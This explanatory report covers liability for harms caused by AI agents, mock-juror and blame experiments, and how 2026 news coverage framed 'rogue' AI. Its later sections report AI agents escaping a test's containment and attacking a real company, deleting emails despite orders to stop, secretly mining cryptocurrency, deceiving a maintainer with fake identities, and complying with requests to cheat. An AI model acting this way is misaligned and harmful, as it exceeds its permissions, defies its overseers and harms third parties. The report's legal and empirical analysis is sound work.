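| Agent maker | Tested how well the agent followed instructions, and built in ways for people to approve its actions |
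| Alice | Told the agent to ask first, which she did, and perhaps watched it work |
| Cloud company | Taken ordinary security measures, which it did |

Everyone on this list might have taken reasonable care and still not prevented the hack, in which case nobody would be liable for negligence. The heating case is easier because the heating company could have set a minimum temperature, and the thermostat's manufacturer could have built in a minimum that no command could override.

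#### Where the members differed

Most of the group thought that courts could resolve many cases with existing law, though claimants would face serious practical obstacles. The members disagreed on several points:

| Issue | One view | The other view |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of proof | Courts already handle complex evidence and shared fault | Agents are in a league of their own, and it may be impossible to find out what went wrong |
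| Unpredictable acts | A truly unforeseeable type of harm may leave nobody liable | Everyone knows that agents are unpredictable, so whoever builds or uses one accepts that risk |
| Precautions by model developers | They can address only general risks, because they cannot anticipate every use | They have the most control over the model and should do more |
| *Rylands v Fletcher*, which makes landowners strictly liable for dangerous things that escape from their land | A useful analogy for an agent that behaves unexpectedly | Agents should not count as dangerous things |
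| Strict liability | It compensates victims without a long argument over who was at fault | It exposes companies to unlimited claims and treats careful and careless ones alike |

A claimant has to show only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the way it came about, so the dispute about unpredictable acts matters less than it seems to. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a British case that Singapore's courts follow, a boy was burned when a paraffin lamp exploded. He won because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Likewise, a heating company that could have foreseen frozen pipes could be liable for them even if it could not have foreseen its agent's reasoning. Foreseeability is harder to show in Alice's case, because few people would expect a request to join a class to lead to identity theft.

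Some claims depend on what somebody knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led one company's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. To cancel the trades, the exchange had to prove that the company had known of the mistake. The majority considered what the programmer knew when writing the program, found no such knowledge and upheld the trades. One judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have recognised the prices as an error. The majority's approach suits a program with fixed rules but is hard to apply to an agent that makes choices its programmer never considered. A company might also use it to avoid responsibility for those choices.

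The group also worried about disclaimers. In Alice's case, the agent maker's terms made her responsible for everything the agent did and included a warning that it might act unexpectedly. If every company in the chain used such terms, consumers would bear most of the risk. The group suggested further study of faster procedures for consumers, requirements to keep records, and presumptions in the claimant's favour, but did not recommend a particular law.

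### Strict liability for developers

If the householder has to prove carelessness, she may lose even though she did nothing wrong. Under strict liability, she would not have to prove it, but legislators would have to decide which company should be liable. The debate usually groups agent makers and model developers together as "developers".

The Future of Life Institute (2023) argued that developers should bear more of the liability when they know things about a system that operators may never learn, such as how it was tested and what data it was trained on. According to an essay in Noema, developers are liable for negligence only if they omit well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. A developer that runs all the standard tests is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail.

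Haykel, like Gabison and Xian, also uses the lowest-cost test to support developer liability. Some invented figures show how the test can favour it:

- One hundred heating companies use the same agent, and each winter it causes ten accidents costing 20,000 euros each, or 200,000 euros in total.
- The agent maker could add a minimum temperature for 50,000 euros.
- Each heating company could instead build its own safeguard for 5,000 euros, or 500,000 euros in total.

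If the agent maker is liable, it will spend 50,000 euros on the safeguard to avoid paying 200,000. If the heating companies are liable, each expects to lose 2,000 euros a winter and will not spend 5,000 to prevent it. They could each pay the agent maker 500 euros to add the safeguard, but somebody would have to organise a hundred companies.

The main objection is that developers would have to pay for uses they can neither see nor control. The heating company may be the only one that knows that certain homes have old pipes or that a customer is elderly, and it will be less careful about these risks if another company always pays. The developer of a general-purpose model would face this problem across thousands of products.

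This objection is strongest against unlimited liability. IMDA's group discussed restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer cases, capping the amount, or covering only people within one or two steps of the agent's act. The EU has limited strict liability by type of loss. The objection that strict liability treats careful and careless developers alike is weaker, since a careful developer should have fewer accidents to pay for.

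Haykel also considers a milder reform, which resembles the EU's presumptions. If a claimant showed that she was injured because an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the court would presume the developer liable. The developer could avoid liability by proving that it had complied or, where no standards existed, that it had used reasonable safeguards. This would help claimants who lack evidence, but the householder would still receive nothing if everyone had been careful.

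### Strict liability for operators

The operator decides to use an agent, chooses its task and permissions, and benefits from the work. It may also be the only company the victim can identify. The householder, for example, knows who supplies her heating but may not know whose model runs the agent.

*Insuring emerging risks* suggests that courts could plausibly extend employers' vicarious liability to cover AI agents acting for users or designers. The heating company would then have to pay for the agent's mistake as it would for a careless technician's.

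The proposed RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would also move responsibility towards professional operators, but without making them strictly liable. Haykel explains that developers would be immune from liability for errors in AI products used by doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals. In return, developers would have to publish details of each product's training data, limitations and known ways of failing. The professionals would be fully accountable for their advice and decisions. Holding a doctor accountable is reasonable if the doctor can check an AI's suggestion before acting on it, but much less so if an agent has already acted.

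The main objection to strict liability for operators is that they cannot repair a defect in somebody else's model. An operator may also be a small business or a private person. Under a strict rule without exceptions, Andrew would owe compensation for the cancelled place on the gym's waiting list, however careful he had been.

Britain has taken the opposite course with self-driving cars, as the policy organisation interface describes in a brief on AI agents. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and the companies behind the system are responsible instead. A 2018 act requires the car's insurer to compensate victims first and lets it reclaim the money from whoever was at fault. IMDA's group considered a similar arrangement for agents, in which one party would pay at once and then recover contributions from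 the others.

In the heating case, this would get the householder her 20,000 euros quickly and leave the companies to argue among themselves. The heating company would have the harder task, because it would need evidence from inside the agent maker's system. If it had accepted the agent maker's standard exclusion of liability, it might recover nothing, even for a defect that only the agent maker could have fixed.

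## Experiments on whom people blame and how news wording affects them

If the frozen pipes led to a negligence trial in an American court, a jury would usually decide how much fault each company bore. The agent could not be a defendant, but some jurors would still blame it. Researchers have begun to study whom people blame in such cases, and whether they blame users less when an AI system makes more of the decisions. Others have tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it.

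### Jurors who blame the AI

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors for *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* Each participant judged two of four invented cases. In one, criminals faked a kidnapping with a cloned voice. The others involved a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted a business's data. The participants worked in three rounds:

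1. They divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI company and the AI system itself.
2. They learned that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law turns fault into damages, and divided it once more while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

In the first round, 36 percent of participants gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. They did so most often in the manuscript and data-loss cases, where the AI company had also contributed to the harm. One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for the lost data because it had acted "without checking with anyone first". Another blamed it less, reasoning that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

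An employer normally takes on all of an employee's share of the fault. If AI companies answered for their systems the same way, the AI's share would move entirely to the company in the second round. Nguyen and colleagues call any of that share that moves to the victim or user "blame leakage". In the first round, three participants divided the fault for the leaked manuscript identically, with 10 percent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI, but their second-round answers differed. The last two columns show the result for a loss of $100,000 if each defendant pays only its own share.

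| What the participant did with the AI's 15% | Victim | Company | User | Victim can recover | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Raised the victim's and user's shares and cut the company's | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 judgments. In 71 of them (73 percent), some of that blame went to the victim, the user or both. But this count includes people who raised every share in proportion, which is also how American courts usually redistribute the share of a defendant who cannot pay. Blame shifted to the victim or user by more than a proportional increase in only 26 of 95 judgments (27 percent). The 27 percent figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame away from the company,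 though the 73 percent figure matters to anyone who thinks the company should answer for everything its system does.

Even the lower figure may be too high. Every participant had to drop the AI in the second round, and no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still listed, so it is unclear how many would have changed their answers anyway. Listing the AI as a party may also have encouraged people to blame it. Participants decided alone from short summaries, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another.

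The data-loss case resembles the PocketOS deletion, except that the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. In the second round, participants gave the victim an average of 41 percent of the fault. In a third of the 51 judgments in one group, the victim's share was between 50 and 70 percent, and a victim with that share would recover no damages in Georgia.

Knowing about such thresholds seldom changed the outcome. Participants who had learned a rule with a threshold crossed it in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant reduced the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to save the claim, and gave essentially the same reasons as before. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely make careless AI companies and users jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect the user's share from the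 company, but would still lose any share that had shifted to the victim.

### When the AI chooses the crime

Jurors might also judge an AI differently depending on how much it decided for itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments with British and American participants. In every version of the story, a bank hack costs somebody money. Participants rated how far each party had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. Each party had a separate scale from 0 to 100, so participants could blame one more without blaming another less.

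The second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied what the user had asked for:

| User's instruction | What the AI decided | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | Neither the goal nor the means | 87 | 47 |
| Make money | To do it by hacking | 50 | 74 |
| Nothing of the kind | To gain power through money, and to get the money by hacking | 49 | 73 |

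People blamed the user most when the user ordered a crime, and blamed the AI most when it chose the crime itself. It made almost no difference whether the AI had also chosen its goal. Carro and Lagnado explain the results mainly by autonomy and intention, but the first two stories differ in what the user wants as well as in the AI's freedom. The first user wants to rob people and the second does not, so the second would deserve less blame even if a human assistant had done the hacking.

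The third experiment resembles the test Paul Ohm proposed to the Senate, in which "OpenAI employee" replaces "AI agent". Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack. Participants gave this person an average of 94 for blame, 20 points more than they had given an AI that made the same choice. A reader who tries Ohm's substitution may therefore judge the conduct more harshly because people expect more of a human. The comparison is imperfect because the instruction also came from an AI instead of a person.

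In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer. When the developer had skipped security tests, participants considered the developer about as much a cause of the loss as the AI that did the hacking. Their ratings of the user fell, although this user had also left the AI unsupervised, and their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Whether jurors or newspaper readers hear about the developer may therefore matter a great deal for an operator.

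Even describing the AI in more detail seemed to reduce blame for the user. In the fifth experiment's story, a language model planned the hack and an "agentic tool" carried it out. Blame for a user who had asked only for money was 28, compared with 50 in an experiment whose story mentioned a single AI system. But the two experiments had different participants, with average ages of 45 and 38, so the description may not explain the whole difference.

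All five experiments used variations of one fictional crime with undisputed facts. In the MJ Rathbun case, people still disagree about whether the operator ordered the attack, and the answer determines which row of the table applies to the operator.

### Vague goals and dishonest users

A person who wants a dishonest result does not have to ask for it openly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which 597 Americans saw ten die rolls. They earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid the most. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest instructed a simple program to do it:

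| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to see themselves as cheats. Someone can turn a dial towards profit without ever mentioning a false report, but can hardly deny what they are doing when they write "if the die shows 2, report 6". In a second study, about 600 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar.

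The figure for the dial should be read with some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. A person who picked a setting at random would therefore have counted as honest about 14 percent of the time, close to the observed rate. The main result held when Köbis and colleagues measured the reported numbers instead, and when they relabelled the dial, but a random setting would usually have inflated the reported numbers too. The experiment is good evidence that vague controls produce more cheating, but it does not show that 85 percent of people are looking for an excuse to cheat.

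Participants in a third study gave written instructions, as people usually do with AI agents. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same proportion as in the group that wrote rules. They asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked people. In another version, participants reported earnings subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and people to declare 85.0 percent.

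The larger difference was that the AI models obeyed more often than the human agents. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying. The AI models carried out about 95 percent in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now long out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. The most effective safeguard was to add an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating to the end of the user's instruction. General reminders about honesty worked less well.

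The die game paid participants at most 60 cents and had no identifiable victim. People might be more careful with an agent that could empty a stranger's bank account. They might also be more tempted if the agent could make them rich.

These results are a reason not to excuse operators merely because an agent chose the means. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, users who left the means open received much less blame than users who ordered the hacking. If the law followed that intuition, a dishonest operator could reduce the risk of liability by asking for a profit without asking how the agent would make it. Yao's comparison with independent contractors has this weakness, because it generally spares the user from liability for the agent's methods. A court could reduce the problem by considering what the operator expected or ignored, as well as what they wrote.

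### Experiments on human-like wording

Critics of phrases such as "going rogue" worry that readers will blame the machine and forget the company. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of describing AI in human-like language in general. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems. The articles came in two versions with the same facts. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

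Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible they were for various harms. They also answered questions about losing control of AI, safety testing, replacing workers and AI's overall effect on society. Hou and colleagues analysed 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test.

The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of no effect means the results were three times as probable if the wording made no difference as they were if it did. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect on every question except one about teachers' competence, where it was inconclusive.

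For language models alone, the evidence was weaker. On the four questions most relevant to agents, it favoured no effect on how much responsibility people assigned to developers, but was inconclusive about users' and the AI's responsibility and about loss of control.

A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative, so one reading session can change opinions. They also became less confident in safety testing, but some of that change may be because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the articles. Their views about losing control showed no clear change, and the evidence suggested little or no change in how they ranked users and developers.

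Describing an AI as autonomous is a different kind of change, because it tells readers something about what the system can do. In four experiments with 2,702 Americans, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, 2025) described a fictional assistant called Corion as autonomous, as able to feel, as both or as neither. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time and choose its own goals.

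Reading about the autonomous version made people slightly more likely to think that AI in general could harm them and others. The difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 0.28 standard deviations, in the first experiment, but only about 0.1 standard deviations in the largest. It did not increase their support for bans on advanced AI. The proposed bans covered things like AI-enhanced humans and sentient AI, so we can infer little from their answers about support for company liability or a duty to report incidents.

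The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Hou and colleagues had 175 and 162 participants in their two language-model groups. A simple comparison of groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, so it could easily miss an effect as small as the one Pauketat and colleagues found.

Other evidence on the link between human-like descriptions and blame is mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo, in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. But among Nguyen's mock jurors, those who thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI.

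None of these experiments tested the word "rogue". A "rogue" headline reports an incident and makes an accusation, while the articles in Hou and colleagues' study did neither. The word could therefore have a larger effect than "think" or "decide", though this is a guess.

### How often the news uses such wording

How often news articles use human-like wording for AI depends on what researchers count. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) found that 45.5 percent of articles about language models presented the technology as acting for itself, but only 8.8 percent also presented it as having a mind. "The agent deleted the database" fits only the first category, because it describes what the software did without attributing thoughts or motives to it.

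Researchers at Iowa State University studied how news writers use verbs such as "learns" when writing about AI. They were surprised that writers did not typically describe AI in human terms, and that even these verbs did not always treat it as a person, News From The States reports. According to SciTechDaily, they left open whether occasional uses have "an outsized effect" on readers. That question matters for "rogue", a word readers might see only a few times but remember.

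News headlines seem to describe AI in human terms more than other writing does. *AnthroScore* (2024) reports more human-like language in headlines than in research abstracts, and the most human-like headlines typically use verbs such as "beat" and "fool". ChatGPT probably made such language more common. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) describes a marked increase in expressions such as "AI said" after its release, although the sample from the earlier months was too small for statistical significance.

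Besides their choice of verbs, articles assign responsibility through the causes and solutions they describe. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) reports that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, when covering ethical problems with generative AI, pointed to society-level causes and solutions more often than individual ones. All of these counts predate the Hugging Face intrusion, so they show what readers were used to before summer 2026, not how reporters described the incident.

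### "Going rogue" in the summer of 2026

Two headlines from the week OpenAI disclosed the intrusion show that editors could focus on either the models or the company. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News also ran, presents the models as the ones who acted. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), published by Time the next day, presents the company as responsible for the failure.

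The articles differ less than their headlines do. Ortutay and colleagues wrote that the technology "apparently decided on its own" to target Hugging Face, but they also reported that OpenAI had reduced its safeguards, and quoted a critic who said that containment should come first. Booth wrote that the models "broke containment, and attacked a real company". Readers of either full article would learn that the agents chose the target and that OpenAI had set up the test, while those who saw only a headline would learn just one of these facts or neither. The Daily Beast's headline, *AI Goes Rogue in Terrifying New Incident*, does not name a company.

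In August, Kamal Ahmed, an editor at Fortune, argued in *‘Going rogue’* (2026) that such language is convenient for AI companies. If people believe that agents act autonomously, he wrote, human responsibility "dissipates". He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks that human-like language makes controlling AI "much harder than it already is". Ahmed also borrows the phrase "accountability laundering" from the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who had used it months earlier to describe how designers, deployers, business customers and users can each blame somebody else.

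Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of autonomy lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its models look extremely powerful. The computer scientist Newport likewise thinks the real problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness", as he writes in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?*.

Seth weakened his case by saying that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed describes another test, by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The institute said that the agent showed autonomy and deception "without specific prompting". A company can be responsible for such an act without having ordered it, so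 critics of the word "rogue" do not need to claim that the agents merely obeyed.

David Krueger, the founder of the campaign group Evitable, had no such reservations about the word. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, also wrote for Fortune, four months before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. He described three incidents from the previous three weeks:

- MJ Rathbun published its attack on Scott Shambaugh.
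- An agent deleted the emails of an AI safety director at Meta while she repeatedly told it to stop.
- A Chinese agent secretly used computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

He wrote, "One incident is a curiosity. Three in three weeks is a pattern." He argued that the danger is real but did not discuss whether a milder word would hide it.

Others took up that point after July. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports safety experts' view that OpenAI's models had crossed the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. Häggström's *Going rogue* responds to a Live Science article that denied the models had gone rogue, and calls the intrusion "the clearest warning shot so far". The worry is that readers who hear only about a badly run test will expect better management to solve the problem, even if the agents are becoming harder to control.

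Both worries could be justified, because a word can make people more alert to a danger and also less critical of whoever caused it. But people who use the word "rogue" can still criticize the company. Common Dreams reports that when others praised OpenAI for disclosing the intrusion, Krueger replied, "I will celebrate when they stop putting my life at risk." People who reject the word can also take the danger seriously. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the term unhelpful clickbait, but also reports that increasingly worried researchers want AI development to slow down.

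The experiments on blame suggest that the word "rogue" may be fairly harmless in a newspaper but more harmful in a courtroom. Carro and Lagnado's participants could give both the AI and its developer high ratings, and they did. Readers may similarly think that an agent went rogue and that OpenAI was reckless. Jurors, however, must assign shares of fault that add up to 100 percent. If a juror first gives the agent 15 percent and then has to remove it, some of that share may go to the victim. Nobody has shown, though, that reading "rogue" makes jurors give an AI more of the fault.

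### Polls and lasting opinion

Americans worried about AI long before the summer of 2026. Pauketat and colleagues cite a nationally representative 2021 survey in which 51 percent thought AI might harm them personally and 69 percent thought it might harm people in the United States. These worries had grown by 2023, when 48 percent agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. High concern in late 2026 would therefore not be evidence that the summer's headlines caused it.

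A rise in concern between June and August 2026 would not show that news wording had an effect either. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, describes how a resignation at Anthropic drew public attention along with the Hugging Face intrusion. Demonstrators had also marched through San Francisco on 11 July to demand an end to the AI race. People might have become more worried because of the resignation, the march or the intrusion itself, which would be alarming however it was reported.

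Comparing the readers of different outlets does not isolate the effect of the word "rogue". In an invented example, concern rises by eight points among people who saw "rogue" headlines and by five among people who saw other headlines. The extra three points might come from the word, from the rest of the coverage, or from people who were already nervous about AI clicking on the more frightening headline.

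Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the wording at random, but they measured opinions in the same session as the reading. Those opinions might fade by the next day or strengthen as people read similar reports for months. They could also reverse, as may have happened when coverage of Moltbook turned from wonder to ridicule within a week. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, still calls for controlled and long-term research.

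Researchers could test the effect of headlines directly by giving everyone the same report of the Hugging Face intrusion, half of them with the Associated Press headline and half with Time's. They could then ask each person to divide the fault and rate the danger, and ask again a month later. To reliably detect an effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation, they would need about 1,600 people for each headline, plus enough extra to replace those who did not return.
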